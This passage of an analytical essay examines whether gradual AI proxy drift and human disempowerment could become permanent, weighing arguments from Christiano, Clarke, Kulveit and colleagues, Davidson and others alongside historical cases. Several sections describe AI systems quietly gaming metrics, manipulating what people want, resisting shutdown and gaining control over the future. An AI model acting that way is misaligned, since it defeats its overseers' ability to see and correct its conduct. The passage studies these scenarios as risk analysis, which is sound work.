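In the discussion under Critch's post, Shulman argued that Critch's scenarios are hard to construct without an extreme failure of one-to-one alignment, meaning AI systems that do what their own users want. He allowed that the United States and China might wreck the world by knowingly taking enormous risks, even with aligned advisers, though he thought they probably wouldn't. Another participant offered a case in which nobody takes such a risk knowingly:

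1. Leaders on each side delegate most military decisions to AI systems, wrongly believing them to be extremely competent at this work.
2. The systems mostly try to do what their leaders want. They make commitments to retaliate at once if certain things happen, tell the leaders about them, and convince them in good faith that this is the best strategy and won't lead to an existential catastrophe.
3. Something triggers the commitments. The fighting moves too fast for the leaders to intervene, or they decide that the systems are still their best chance.
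4. The systems are bad at bargaining and remain unsure how determined the other side is, so they fight until humanity is extinct or has collapsed beyond recovery.

Shulman found it implausible that leaders would delegate so completely and irreversibly to systems this incompetent. He expected that AI powerful enough for nuclear weapons to be launched on a hair trigger without human direction would not be awful at forecasting the danger. Bargaining problems might still lead to mutual destruction, but this shouldn't usually surprise leaders, because they should have the AI's estimate of how likely it is.

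The other participant was less sure. Leaders might see a system outperform them in many areas and wrongly infer that it would also do so in war, and competition might push them to use it before anyone had properly tested whether it would. Leaders in the past have similarly relied on overconfident military bureaucracies. Even if leaders could take back control, they might not dare to do so during a war.

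Some sources suggest that people would trust such a system too much. According to *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading*, from the University of Pennsylvania's Perry World House, automation bias in national security makes accidents, misjudgments and unintended escalation more likely. *From Reliability to Fit*, a US Army War College publication, notes that people often trust a generally reliable model even when they know that it sometimes fails. It cites Zerilli and colleagues, who argue that AI can be most dangerous when it is most reliable, because failures keep people paying attention. A reliable military system might go for years without a mistake, and its first mistake could start a war.

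But a general tendency to over-trust machines is weak evidence that heads of government would give them full control of nuclear forces. Shulman's objection seems strongest if the system must be very capable to get the job and very incompetent to start the war. The objection is weaker if the system's skills are uneven. For example, it could be very good at logistics and targeting, which commanders can test in exercises, but poor at judging a rival's resolve, which they can hardly test.

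Even if the case is plausible, it doesn't describe a united humanity, because a single world ruler would have no one to go to war with. It is a mixed case. The war requires both disunity and the false belief, since leaders who understood the systems would not have trusted them with these decisions. Neither government seeks a treaty against hair-trigger commitments, because the shared error leads each to think that its own commitments are making it safer.

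### Governments that had no rival

Two cases from recent history come closer to a single authority steering by a bad measure.

In 1958 China's leaders launched the Great Leap Forward, a campaign to transform agriculture and industry within a few years. Local officials reported enormous harvests, partly because an honest official looked like a failure beside neighbours who exaggerated. The government announced a grain harvest of 375 million tonnes for 1958, but the later official figure was about 200 million. Believing they had a surplus, the leaders cut the area planted with grain by about 9% in 1959. The harvest fell to about 170 million tonnes, but state purchases rose to 67 million, roughly 40% of the crop, up from about 25% in 1957.

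Some Chinese leaders noticed the problems with the Great Leap Forward fairly early. The defence minister, Peng Dehuai, criticised the campaign in July 1959, and Mao dismissed him. In August, the government cut its figure for the 1958 grain harvest to 250 million tonnes, which was still far too high. It began a serious retreat only in late 1960 and imported grain in 1961. Most estimates of the deaths from the famine fall between 15 and 45 million.

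The exaggeration was partly a collective action problem among local officials, since each would have been safer reporting honestly if the others had too. But the officials all answered to one leadership, so a treaty with another government would not have made their figures more accurate. The leadership could have solved the problem by protecting people who reported bad news, but it punished them instead.

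The second case is an automated programme that the Australian government used from 2015 to find people it had overpaid in welfare. The programme, which became known as Robodebt, compared people's benefit claims with annual income records from the tax office, and often spread a person's annual income evenly over 26 fortnights. Someone who earned A$26,000 in six months of work, and then correctly claimed benefits while unemployed, would appear to have earned A$1,000 every fortnight and would receive a demand for repayment. By late 2016 the government was sending around 20,000 letters a week, roughly as many as it had previously sent in a year.

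The people who received these letters could see the error because they had their own payslips. Many complained, and some won appeals. The government stopped relying on averaged income alone in November 2019, the month it conceded a test case in the Federal Court. When the court approved a settlement in 2021, the judge found that the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.76 billion from about 433,000 people and had collected about A$751 million of it.

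A royal commission later established that government lawyers had warned in 2014, before the programme began, that the method would need a change in the law. Some officials therefore knew enough to stop Robodebt, and the government could have stopped it at any time, but news of recovered debts was more welcome than legal advice.

These cases are good evidence that removing rivals doesn't remove bad measures, but much weaker evidence that humanity could follow a bad measure forever. Villagers could see that the granaries were empty, and welfare recipients could read their payslips. Christiano's scenario requires a world in which nobody can see such errors. We can't find a clear historical example of that world, because we only know about the errors that somebody eventually discovered.

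### Not knowing, not agreeing and not being able

Someone who thinks drift is only a coordination failure can use the same history. Errors come to light, as they do for a while even in *What failure looks like*. Christiano said that if the problems he described are real, we will probably get clear experimental evidence in advance. People could also stop without knowing what is wrong, as long as they noticed that they no longer understood what their machines were doing, which should be easy. A united humanity could then slow down and investigate, and if it didn't, the failure would be one of collective will.

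This strong argument seems right when people can tell that something is wrong but stay in the race because they fear their rivals. However, "collective will" is too broad. A single ruler can also ignore a warning because he enjoys the benefits or dislikes the messenger, and no agreement would change that. More importantly, people may fail to act for three reasons that call for different remedies.

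| What is missing | What it looks like | What would help |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | The figures look excellent and would look excellent either way | Independent evidence, or AI that doesn't drift |
| Agreement | Each country sees the danger but won't stop alone | Treaties, penalties, ways to check compliance |
| Means | Everyone wants to fix the system, but nobody knows how, or everyone needs it to eat | Repairs that people can carry out, or substitutes prepared in advance |

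*What failure looks like* describes three obstacles to correcting the drift. There may be no moment when a consensus recognises the failure. States that slow down fall behind the others, and repair becomes too hard for human reasoning. Only the competition between states is a coordination failure in the ordinary sense. People might also come to prefer the drifted world, in which case they would know about the drift, agree about it and be able to reverse it, but choose not to.

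The objection about noticing our own ignorance does narrow the first row. But ignorance, though a reason for caution, is a poor guide to when to stop, because people already live with many things they don't understand and most of them work. A united humanity would give up most of what AI had to offer if it stopped everything it didn't understand, and if it stopped only what looked wrong, it would be relying on appearances again.

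The obstacles can also make each other worse. Governments reading the same ambiguous figures may fail to agree on a treaty because they disagree about the danger, even if their interests don't conflict. In that case, better evidence might help more than better diplomacy. But countries that can't agree to slow down have less time to collect that evidence.

Let K be the year in which people have good enough evidence to act, and M the last year in which they still have the means. If K comes before M, they have M − K years to reach an agreement, and if they waste those years it is fair to call the result a coordination failure. If K comes after M, even perfect cooperation from year K on would be useless.

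If people acted together earlier, they could move both dates. Slowing down would delay M, and a serious investigation, perhaps with help from AI systems that would tell people the truth, might bring K forward. The optimist expects a united humanity to easily open a wide gap between the two. Christiano's account implies that K may hardly move, however long people wait, because they would be studying the same reports that looked fine before.

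## Whether drift can become permanent when no AI resists correction

If no AI system ever resists correction, people may never lose the means to correct drift. A society that discovered after fifty years that its AI systems were serving the wrong goals could still change them. It would have lost a great deal in the meantime, but the loss would not be existential, because it would not be permanent. Anyone who thinks that drift alone could be existential therefore has to explain what would permanently prevent people from fixing it, rather than delay them for a decade or two.

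### Clarke's five mechanisms

Clarke proposed five mechanisms that could keep the world of Part I in place. Three are reasons people might put off fixing the problem even though some can see the danger. The other two, dependency and opposition, are supposed to turn the delay into lock-in.

Clarke begins with short-term incentives and collective action. Firms want profit and governments want re-election, and any that give up AI fall behind rivals that keep using it. This competition is a collective action problem, like that of the 20 firms, but short-sightedness is not, because a president with no foreign rival may still care more about the next election than the next century.

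The next mechanism is regulatory capture, in which people who profit from the systems weaken the rules that would restrain them. Clarke's example is Facebook, which spent $17 million lobbying the US government in 2019, when regulators were trying to restrain it. This is a conflict of interest, since Facebook would not gain from a joint agreement to stop. The public, however, has a collective action problem in opposing such a company because, as Olson argued, each member of a large group gains little from their own effort.

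Ambiguity about whether life is improving makes both of these problems worse. People who think all is well can point to rising figures, while their opponents may have only a vague sense that life could be better. The problem here is a lack of knowledge, which also makes it harder for people to agree.

Dependence on AI and the loss of human skills would leave people without the means to correct drift. Clarke asks what we would do if researchers found that using electricity would eventually make our future worse. We would probably modify the network and fund studies to refute the finding, but we wouldn't switch it off. Once AI systems do the work of doctors and lawyers, societies would save money by closing most medical and law schools, and then nobody could take the work back. Even a single ruler of the whole world would face these difficulties.

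In Clarke's final mechanism, AI systems oppose people's attempts to take back influence, and this opposition may be quiet or open. When it is quiet, the figures look excellent because the systems optimise them, while persuasive media gradually change what people notice and want. When it is open, the systems resist being switched off because that would lower their scores. Clarke expected much less open resistance from narrow systems with short time horizons. For example, an AI police service that minimises complaints by the end of each day would not run a long advertising campaign against complaining, though it might give better protection to people who don't complain.

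| Mechanism | Is it a collective action problem? | Does it remain if no AI seeks power? |
|---|---|---|
| Short-term incentives and collective action | Mostly | Yes |
| Regulatory capture | Only for the public that opposes it | Yes |
| Genuine ambiguity | No, people lack knowledge | Yes |
| Dependency and deskilling | No, people lack the means | Yes |
| Opposition | No | Only the quiet form |

Rohin Shah commented that dependency and opposition were his main reasons for expecting lock-in and that the other three mattered less. If he is right, coordination failures may explain much of the delay but little of why the drift becomes permanent.

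### Three precedents

Clarke's closest historical analogy is the colonisation of New Zealand. In 1769 the Māori were the only people there. The British offered guns and metal tools for land. Each tribe was better off trading, because tribes without guns suffered terribly in the Musket Wars, but the tribes lost collectively. In 1848 the British bought over 30% of the country for about NZ$225,000 in today's money, and the land let more settlers come. The harm was not obvious at first because trade made the Māori richer, and around 540 chiefs signed the Māori version of the Treaty of Waitangi knowing that it would bring more settlers. Once established, the British broke agreements about how they would use the land, confiscated more of it under an 1863 law and fought the New Zealand Wars. By 1872 they had a large share of the influence over the country's future.

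Shah thought this was quite close to how he would expect AI failure to go. But it's an awkward precedent for a world where no AI seeks power, because the British sought power and fought to keep it. Rivalry between tribes helped the British get established, and war and confiscation made the tribes' loss very hard to reverse.

Agriculture fits the supposition better, since crops can't resist being abandoned. Early farmers were arguably less healthy than the foragers before them, with poorer diets and more epidemics, although archaeologists dispute this. Farming spread because it supported larger populations, which could push foragers off their land. A community that had farmed for several generations could hardly go back, because foraging wouldn't have fed everyone and its members had probably lost the skills. Rivalry between groups and dependence on farming were enough to keep this arrangement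 in place for thousands of years. Yet people eventually became much healthier without giving up farming, so a very long delay isn't necessarily permanent.

In the third case, climate change, Clarke finds that the first three mechanisms delayed action until some of the damage was irreversible. That damage is irreversible because of the physics of the climate, so the case is better evidence of delay than of lock-in. Clarke calls the historical evidence far from decisive and suggests looking for cases where the same mechanisms operated without leading to lock-in. That seems the right test, because a list of arrangements that lasted leaves out those that people undid.

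### Locked into AI, or into bad AI?

The AI researcher Neel Nanda surveyed the main ways AI might cause a catastrophe and treated proxy drift as separate from power-seeking. A commenter objected that drift can't be existential without power-seeking. The commenter argued that dependence explains why we might become stuck with AI, but not why that AI would stay misaligned. An economy that can't do without AI has no long-term problem if people can still find and fix what is wrong with the AI.

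Nanda had compared the difficulty to that of banning social media. The commenter thought a better comparison was changing social media after its release, which has not been so hard. YouTube's recommendation system at first maximised clicks, and YouTube later modified it to learn from human feedback.

The commenter asked whether any mechanism on Clarke's list could plausibly cause an existential catastrophe from misaligned AI without power-seeking. Collective action problems and ambiguity are real, but the commenter saw no apparent reason why they would be much worse in several hundred years than they are now, unless AI systems were working to worsen them. The commenter saw regulatory capture as a problem of companies with bad values, which aligning AI with its owners would not fix. The commenter also argued that dependence on AI locks in only the use of AI in general, and that opposition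 is itself power-seeking.

Christiano agreed that the catastrophic versions of Part I are a kind of misaligned power-seeking, which he called "the main way the problem is locked in". To a lesser extent, he thought, proxy drift might stop people from using AI for problems without quick feedback, such as improving government. He regarded this as a missed opportunity, like the failures of the education system, rather than an existential risk.

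This is a large concession from Christiano, who told the story, and it is the strongest support for dismissing drift without power-seeking. The YouTube example is weaker than the argument around it. YouTube moved from clicks to the time people spend watching, and later added surveys of whether viewers were satisfied. Each of these is another proxy, though probably a better one. The company also had a commercial reason to change, because misleading titles annoy viewers, and it owned the system outright. Christiano's story already includes successful repairs like these in its early years. We would need to know whether such repairs keep succeeding when the flaw is harder to see and the people in charge profit from it.

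Suppose the yearly chance that people notice the drift, agree on a repair and carry it out starts at 1%. The table compares what happens if this chance stays the same with what happens if it shrinks by a twentieth every year.

| Years | Chance that people have fixed the drift, if the yearly chance stays at 1% | Chance if the yearly chance shrinks by a twentieth each year |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10% | 8% |
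| 50 | 39% | 17% |
| 100 | 63% | 18% |
| 500 | 99% | 18% |

After ten years the two worlds are hard to tell apart. After 500, people have almost certainly recovered in the first, but in the second there is an 82% chance that they never will, even though every attempt could have succeeded. The commenter assumes the first world in claiming that things would be no worse in several hundred years. Lock-in without power-seeking therefore requires some reason for the yearly chance of recovery to keep falling towards zero.

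### Why the chance of repair might fall

Nanda's survey offers some possible reasons. Societies usually correct their proxies as the flaws come to light. Profit is a poor measure of what is good for society, for example, but taxes and laws on pollution have made the world much cleaner than it would otherwise be. He thought three things determine whether this continues to work with AI:

- **Pace.** Governments already struggle to regulate drones and social media, and AI may change faster than either.
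- **Comprehensibility.** It took a long time to discourage smoking, partly because the link to lung cancer is noisy and takes decades to show. AI systems are mostly opaque.
- **Lock-in.** Fossil fuels do clear harm but are so useful that they are very hard to give up.

Pace and comprehensibility affect whether people learn of the drift in time, even if no AI resists correction. But neither has to get steadily worse. Better tools for inspecting AI systems would improve comprehensibility, and very fast change might eventually slow down. Nanda found it highly unclear whether drift would lead to an existential catastrophe, and thought we might suffer a lot of short-term damage and then fix the problem.

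In a 2021 interview with Daniel Filan, Christiano gave two reasons why people may be unable to take back work they have delegated to AI. First, they may have nothing else comparably efficient to delegate it to, which he said could be a very hard coordination problem. Second, if AI systems outnumber people ten to one and do most of the work, including the fighting, they could stop people from taking it back. If no AI seeks power, the second reason doesn't apply. The first still does, but it has the weakness that the commenter found in dependence, because people could replace bad AI with better AI if they knew how to build it.

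In the discussion under *Some thoughts on risks from narrow, non-agentic AI*, a critic asked Christiano why people couldn't keep working on alignment and replace the systems later. He answered that they might keep failing, because the problem is very hard or because they don't try hard enough. He thought serious investment might begin only 5 to 10 years before technological change became explosively fast. After that, he said, an attempt to replace the systems might meet resistance, or everything might look fine because people had permanently lost the ability to perceive or act in the real world, especially beyond the Earth.

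That last possibility is a form of lock-in that doesn't require any machine to resist correction. The contented city that gets its news from an AI system could remain that way indefinitely while the rest of the economy grew beyond its reach. But if no AI resists correction, this is less likely than Christiano's wording suggests. If people still own the machines, and the machines obey, they can order an expedition to investigate. The lock-in would last only if people couldn't understand what the expedition found or weren't interested in sending it.

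People could also come to want the wrong things. Christiano told Filan that he worries about the kind of people we will become if machines do most of the thinking, because a society doesn't get many attempts at working out what it values. If it takes a bad path, its members will be happy with where they end up, and nobody outside it will suggest trying again. The yearly chance of repair might then fall to zero, since no one would want a repair. It is less clear whether this would be a catastrophe, because most of us have values that our ancestors would have hated, and we don't usually regard our own existence as a disaster.

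Even a permanent state may not be bad enough to count as a catastrophe. Clarke's possibilities range from humans slowly dying out to people leading fairly worthwhile lives with the help of AI whose proxies they have partly corrected. Existing proxies also vary in how much harm they do. Clarke's example of a harmful one is CompStat, which American police departments use to track crime and judge officers. In New York one year, reported crime was down 80%, but officers said in interviews that the real fall was only about 40%. The pressure on academics to publish also does harm, but universities still produce a great deal of valuable research.

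### Institutions that no longer need people

In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) give the most developed argument for why the chance of repair would keep falling. They argue that economies, cultures and states have served people fairly well both because people steer them deliberately, for example by voting, striking or boycotting, and because these systems have needed people in order to work at all. We tend to overlook how much this need matters because we have never seen a society without it.

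In the United States, consumers account for about 70% of spending, and workers have received around 60% of national income for over a century. Firms mostly make what people want because people have money, and most people have money because somebody needs their work. Cultures have also depended on people. Beliefs that ruined their followers tended to disappear along with them, which limited how destructive a culture could become. States have needed taxpayers, soldiers and officials, which gave rulers a reason to educate their subjects and often to give them a vote. Even a dictator needs police who will follow orders, and police sometimes refuse.

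If AI can do all of this work, these constraints disappear even if nobody abolishes them. Citizens may still vote but have less and less effective control over the result. No AI system has to disobey for this to happen. Kulveit and colleagues write that the drift can happen "even while each individual AI system successfully follows the local specification of its goals".

*Position*, a version of the paper for the 2025 ICML machine learning conference, addresses an objection much like Jedlička's, that people would notice the drift and act together to stop it. Its answer is "not necessarily", because the institutions people would use to resist are weakening too. Companies that profit from replacing workers can spend those profits influencing governments and public opinion, which then allow them to replace more workers.

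Attempts to repair one system can also weaken another, which Kulveit and colleagues call shifting the burden. Suppose AI takes most people's jobs, and the government taxes AI companies and gives everyone an income. This solves the economic problem, but citizens who used to fund the state now depend on it, and the state no longer loses much by ignoring them. If the government instead protects people from manipulative AI media, it gains power over what they read. If voters get more power over the government, it becomes more vulnerable to whatever is manipulating them.

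How much this matters depends on how strongly the systems affect one another. Suppose AI directly lowers the responsiveness of the economy, the culture and the state to people by 10 points each, on a 100-point scale. Each point that one of them loses then lowers each of the other two by a further c points. The total loss for each, x, satisfies x = 10 + 2c·x, so x = 10/(1 − 2c).

| Points each of the others loses for every point one system loses (c) | Total loss for each system |
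|---|---|
| 0 | 10 |
| 0.25 | 20 |
| 0.40 | 50 |
| 0.45 | 100 |

If the connection between the systems is weak, the loss doubles and then stops growing, but strengthening the connection by less than a factor of two makes all three systems stop responding to people altogether. These numbers are invented, and nobody has measured the real ones. Kulveit and colleagues make a good case that the systems reinforce each other, but a self-reinforcing process can level off, and their argument for permanence requires that this one keeps growing. We would need the research they call for, into measures of human influence and into tipping points, to find out whether it would.

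Part of their argument is also in tension with the supposition. In their most extreme scenario, people can't afford necessities because AI systems outbid them for land and energy. Systems that spend money for themselves are not simply doing what human owners want, so Christiano's question to Critch about where the proceeds go applies here too. The milder scenario, in which people stay rich and comfortable but lose their say, needs no such systems, but its badness is also the most open to dispute.

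Later work has mostly questioned or extended the first steps. Subramanyam Sahoo (2026) proposed a causal chain in which people delegate more because human decisions are inefficient, lose their skills as a result, and eventually can't resist. Another critic thinks both accounts assume society is healthier at the start than it is. The share of American adults with the lowest level of literacy rose from 19% in 2017 to 28% in 2023, and AI can hardly have caused most of that rise. If the critic is right, people may lose control sooner than Kulveit and colleagues expect, but AI would be less to blame.

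### Evidence from oil states

Kulveit and colleagues support their claim about states with the example of rentier states, which are funded mainly by outside income such as oil revenue. The classic source is a 1987 book that Hazem Beblawi and Giacomo Luciani edited about the Arab world. A government with oil money has little need to tax its citizens, and citizens who pay no tax take less part in politics. The government can also buy the loyalty of the army and the elite. If taxes on AI companies replaced taxes on wages, the same might happen in other states.

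This is a precedent for a state that needs its people less, but political scientists disagree about how general it is. Michael Ross compared 113 countries between 1971 and 1997 and found that those relying on oil tended to be less democratic. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo followed individual countries over a much longer period and found that oil did not generally make them less democratic. Ross and a colleague replied that the effect appears only from about the 1970s, when many governments took over the profits from foreign companies. If so, the effect depends on who collects the money, and a country could still decide that before AI profits become large.

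Norway was already a stable democracy when it found oil, and it has remained one. It is an imperfect test because its government still taxes citizens heavily, but it suggests that strong institutions can survive a windfall. Most of the countries likely to collect large AI profits first also have institutions that predate those profits.

The oil states also differ from the feared future in that they still need people as soldiers and clerks, so they may understate what would happen if a state needed nobody. On the other hand, power in these states concentrates in a royal family or an army, which keeps effective control, whereas disempowerment means that *all* humans lose it.

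The arrangement also doesn't always last. Oil prices collapsed in 1986, Algeria had riots in 1988, and its government allowed opposition parties in 1989, though the army cancelled the national elections a few years later. A government that runs short of oil money needs its citizens again. A government living on AI profits might never run short, which would remove one of the pressures that have forced such states to change. The oil states are therefore some evidence that governments neglect people they don't need, but little evidence on whether the neglect would be permanent.

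### Who would resist, if not the machines?

If every AI system stops when its owner says so, any resistance to repair has to come from people. Kulveit and colleagues already see some of it in AI companies that oppose regulation to protect future profits, and in governments that race one another for economic and strategic advantage. Officials may like AI because it doesn't take bribes or build a power base, as a human subordinate might. Older industries behaved similarly. Clarke reports that five oil companies had spent €251 million since 2010 on lobbying the European Union to weaken climate laws, and Kulveit and colleagues describe the tobacco industry's decades of influence over policy and public attitudes.

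Ordinary voters might also resist correction. Someone whose income comes from a tax on AI companies has good reason to vote against a pause that would cut it, much as people in a coal town vote against closing the mine. She may have no other income, so she need not be deceived or selfish to vote this way.

We can't assume that majorities would get their way anyway. Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page studied 1,779 US policy questions from 1981 to 2002 and found that average citizens' preferences had almost no effect on outcomes after accounting for those of affluent citizens and organised interests. This evidence is weaker than it sounds, because average and affluent citizens mostly wanted the same things, so their influence is hard to separate. Still, the study covers a period when the economy needed nearly everyone's work.

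Whether this resistance is a human coordination failure depends on whether the losers could buy out the winners and still be better off. If they could, and nobody makes the deal, it is one. The same test applied to the 20 firms whose damage fell mostly on the public.

The deal could fail because the losers can't organise, which is Olson's problem, or because one side doesn't trust the other to keep its promise after the change. Suppose the shareholders offer to keep the systems running and share the profits instead. If nobody needs the public's work or taxes any longer, the public has little reason to believe them, because it could do nothing if the payments stopped. So AI that obeys its owners perfectly could still destroy people's ability to make bargains with one another. Calling the result a coordination failure would be correct, but it wouldn't explain why people could no longer make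 bargains they used to manage.

If the winners gain more than everyone else loses, there is no bargain to make, and the losers have lost a conflict of interest. There is also no bargain to make if everyone in a society has come to like the drifted world, since nobody would give it up for another available outcome.

The remedies Kulveit and colleagues discuss still depend heavily on coordination. They suggest requiring human oversight of critical decisions, limiting what AI may own, and taxing AI revenue to support human work. All of these give up some of the wealth AI could produce, so companies have a reason to evade them, and countries that refuse them may grow faster. The most powerful economies might then be those whose people have the least say. Kulveit and colleagues expect such limits to serve mostly as stopgaps. They also say nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping the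 process, and that aligning individual AI systems with their designers' intentions would not be enough.

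## Whether honest AI advisers would prevent it

Several AI researchers reject the claim by Kulveit and colleagues that aligning individual AI systems would not be enough to prevent a gradual loss of human control. They argue that a shareholder or minister with an honest, very capable AI system that tries to do what she wants could ask it whether she is losing control and what she should do about it. She would have years in which to ask, so a gradual loss of control ought to be one of the easier disasters to avoid.

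### Asking the question

In a 2025 online discussion with Kulveit and his co-authors about their paper, AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt said he expects people to ask AI systems what would happen under different ways of running a company or a country. If the systems predict that humans would lose all control, he thinks people will choose something else. He finds it very hard to imagine a world that has solved one-to-one alignment but where nobody asks, or nobody takes the answer seriously.

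He also expects people to want honesty from the AI systems that run their organisations, even if they never ask for advice. Shareholders who learned that things were going badly wrong could then vote for changes. If a few organisations went astray anyway, everyone else's advisers would probably notice, and the courts could intervene. An organisation that still escaped control would take only its own share of the world's resources.

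Greenblatt allowed that problems requiring coordination might be different. A shareholder whose adviser tells her that 20 competing firms are ruining their industry may be unable to do much about it on her own. Kosoy had suggested a way around this in the discussion under Critch's post. If people can build AI that does what its owner wants, they can ask it to design AI that cooperates. She thought uncooperative AI systems would also have a reason to make themselves cooperative if they saw even a small chance that the others would do the same.

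Suppose two rivals get −10 each if both race and 0 each if both hold back. Each can adopt a policy of holding back only if the other has adopted the same policy. If one adopts it and the other refuses, they race as they would have anyway, so neither is worse off. If there is a 10% chance that the other adopts it, the average gain is 0.1 × 10 = 1. Even a small chance therefore makes the policy worthwhile, provided each side can tell whether the other has adopted it. But if there is also a 30% chance that the rival is only pretending, and holding back against a rival who races gives −15, the average loss from being fooled is 0.3 × 5 = 1.5, which is more than the gain. Kosoy claimed only that it seemed plausible that solving one-to-one alignment would also solve the problem of cooperation, and she thought the question needed more research.

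The adviser argument gives little support to the view that drift is only a coordination failure. If honest advisers would have prevented the catastrophe in a world as divided as ours, then their absence was a but-for cause of it, and most of the blame belongs to the AI. Greenblatt and Kosoy both lean towards this conclusion. The argument also depends on having honest advisers, which proxy drift takes away. Christiano's investors had advisers who had learned to make them think their money was achieving something.

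### Copying whatever wins

Greenblatt doesn't think people need to cooperate to stay in power. Shareholders, board members and officials all want to keep the power they have, and he expects this to be enough unless they make a huge mistake about their own interests. In his view, they can hand every decision to AI as long as they still get to spend the profits, and Christiano and Critch had argued over whether they would. Corruption and conflict waste resources, but he thinks they mostly move power from some people to others. He admits that people pursuing power separately could do so much damage to one another that nobody has much left, but he doesn't see a plausible story in which this happens.

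The idea behind this comes largely from *The strategy-stealing assumption* (Christiano, 2019). Christiano assumes that if an unaligned AI finds a good way to gain influence over the distant future, people who start with similar resources could do something equivalent and gain about as much. The influence has to be flexible, meaning that people can later use it for whatever they decide they want. If this holds, people who begin with 99% of the world's resources should expect to keep about 99%.

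If no AI seeks power, there is no power-seeking AI to copy, but the same reasoning applies to a company that cares only about growth. Whatever that company does to grow, the owner of an aligned AI system can tell her system to do the same and to keep the proceeds until she decides how to use them.

Christiano listed ways in which the assumption might fail, even apart from the need to solve alignment. Some, such as an AI that threatens to kill people, don't arise in a world without power-seeking AI, but others do. For example, people care about things besides the distant future. If unaligned AI owns 1% of the world and spends all of it on gaining influence, while people spend only a tenth of their 99%, the AI ends up with 1/(1 + 9.9), or about 9%, of the influence. Christiano considered this a one-time loss and thought a majority might win some of it back, for instance by taxing savers.

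Wei Dai thought this was too glib. If people who had reflected properly would care much more about the distant future, even a one-time loss could destroy much of that future's value. He thought a deeper problem was that an AI system that defers to its user will also defer to her mistakes, and people often misunderstand a subtle strategy and so fail to copy it. A system that worked out what she ultimately wanted and planned for that would compete better, but it would no longer be deferring to what she asks for now.

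Christiano replied that he had in mind a user who asks her AI to make money and keep her in control of the company, rather than one who tells it to start a car company because she has heard they are profitable. Dai pointed out that Christiano's earlier examples were much narrower, such as scheduling an appointment or fixing a bug. He suspected that Christiano was using narrow requests to argue that the AI would be safe and broad ones to argue that it would be competitive. Christiano answered that the narrow systems were only building blocks for training stronger ones, which would act on what the user would prefer after reflection.

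This answer moves the difficulty to working out what the user would prefer after reflection. If somebody gets that slightly wrong, we would expect proxy drift.

Christiano also worried about a failure that matters more here, in which people give their resources to some unaligned AI because it seems like a good idea at the time. Even if researchers know how to align AI, plenty of people may not bother to do it. They would then be giving away their influence even if no rival outcompetes them.

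A participant in the 2025 discussion thought the losses from people ignoring AI advice were tolerable, because those who followed it would keep their influence while the rest lost theirs. If only 1% followed it, humanity's control over the future would fall a hundredfold, which would be terrible but not a total loss. Another participant replied that some problems can be solved only if nearly everyone is sensible. If half of the relevant decision-makers let their advisers negotiate a treaty on AI oversight and the other half think the idea is stupid, the race continues. Similarly, if half of America's officials early in the Covid pandemic had asked an AI how to avoid banning tests for the virus, and the rest had asked how to follow the letter of the law without embarrassment, the ban might well have stayed.

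Strategy-stealing is most convincing for things that people can do with their own money, such as a shareholder copying a good investment. She can't get a treaty this way, because a treaty needs other parties to agree.

### A few people in control, or nobody

If advisers protect only the people who own them, most of humanity may still lose. Tom Davidson, who studies how AI might concentrate power, came to this conclusion in what he called very rough notes on Kulveit and colleagues' paper. He thinks that without misalignment, a few people will probably hold power, rather than everyone losing it. He believes there are coherent scenarios in which all humans lose control even though technical alignment has been solved, but he guesses they are about ten times less likely than extreme power concentration or a catastrophe caused by misalignment. He gives no calculation for the figure.

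Davidson expects people to lose their wages but still own capital. If nobody pays AI systems, all income goes to the owners of capital, who are people. If AI systems do earn wages, competition may push their pay down to the cost of running them, because it is so easy to make more of them, and governments could heavily tax anything they earn above that. He makes a similar argument about culture. AI may produce most of what people read and watch, but people with money would still choose what to buy. Those who fall for exploitative media would visibly do badly and lose status, and others would copy the people who were flourishing.

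He agrees with Kulveit and colleagues that a state which no longer needs its citizens may neglect them, but doesn't see why the same would happen to the people at the top. A few dozen people would control the leading countries and AI companies, and such a small group should find it relatively easy to agree. He asks why, if they had truthful advisers, they would compete so hard that they lost control themselves. In the worst case, they could wait in a bunker while their AI systems fought, and then take charge of whatever the systems had won.

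*The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI* takes the opposite view. Its baseline scenario, if nothing more dramatic goes wrong first, is that people voluntarily grant AI more and more power even when each system is aligned with its user and developer. In this scenario, AI ends up controlling the future and most of its resources, and humans probably don't survive for long. Davidson also expects people to hand over most decisions. He thinks refusing could be a grave mistake, since people are often selfish, closed-minded and incompetent, and well-aligned AI might give them more effective control. The two views differ on whether people could still use the power they had handed over.

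Duvenaud, one of Kulveit's co-authors, has offered monarchy as a precedent. In his account, a king begins with absolute power and owns everything, but his successors end up as figureheads with very little freedom to act and a tiny share of the wealth. This is a good example of formal control outlasting effective control, even for people at the very top. But the power that kings lost went to ministers, parliaments and eventually voters, so Davidson could accept the example as a case of power passing to other people rather than to no one.

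Other participants in the 2025 discussion questioned whether the distinction matters much. One put the chance of something like gradual disempowerment, or extreme concentration of power and the loss of democracy, at about 40%, and suggested about 10% for a direct takeover by scheming AI after precautions. The 40% combines gradual disempowerment with concentration of power, so we can infer little from it about the chance that *everyone* would lose control.

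The two outcomes might feel much the same to people outside the elite, but only the one in which everyone loses control, including the people who ran the AI companies, looks like a coordination failure. If a few people keep control and benefit from it, the rest have lost to people whose interests conflicted with theirs. Davidson's conclusion therefore weakens the claim that the catastrophe would only be a coordination failure, because some people would benefit from the most likely version of it.

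It is also unclear how well the winners would treat everyone else. Greenblatt thought keeping people alive would be very cheap once AI was powerful. One participant doubted this because AI could do more valuable work with the energy and land a person needs. Greenblatt answered that feeding all of humanity costs only about 1% of world output, a share that would fall as the economy grew. The participant replied that keeping everyone as comfortable as they are today would take roughly all of today's output. But after hundredfold growth, even that would cost only about 1% of output, so in the long run the main question is whether the winners want to pay. The participant later asked whether a country that spent heavily on a basic income might lose out to one that focused purely on power, which could start a race to the bottom.

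### When the elite is large and divided

Davidson also tried to make the best case against his own view. He imagined about 20 leading AI companies in several rival blocs, with hundreds of smaller firms adapting their systems for different customers. The AI systems don't seek power, but they aren't well aligned, and whoever uses them freely gets ahead.

People like to think well of what they are doing, so they adopt beliefs that justify it. They decide that an AI system is entitled to pursue its own preferences some of the time, that machines are worthy successors to humans, or that what happens in 20 years doesn't matter. Most people prefer AI that plays down the danger. A minority still uses truthful AI and passes on its warnings, but everyone else takes them as personal attacks. The minority also loses influence, because people who worry about the technology start fewer AI companies.

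He gave several reasons why the elite might not stop this:

- It would include hundreds of company executives and officials, and democratic checks and balances would make agreement harder.
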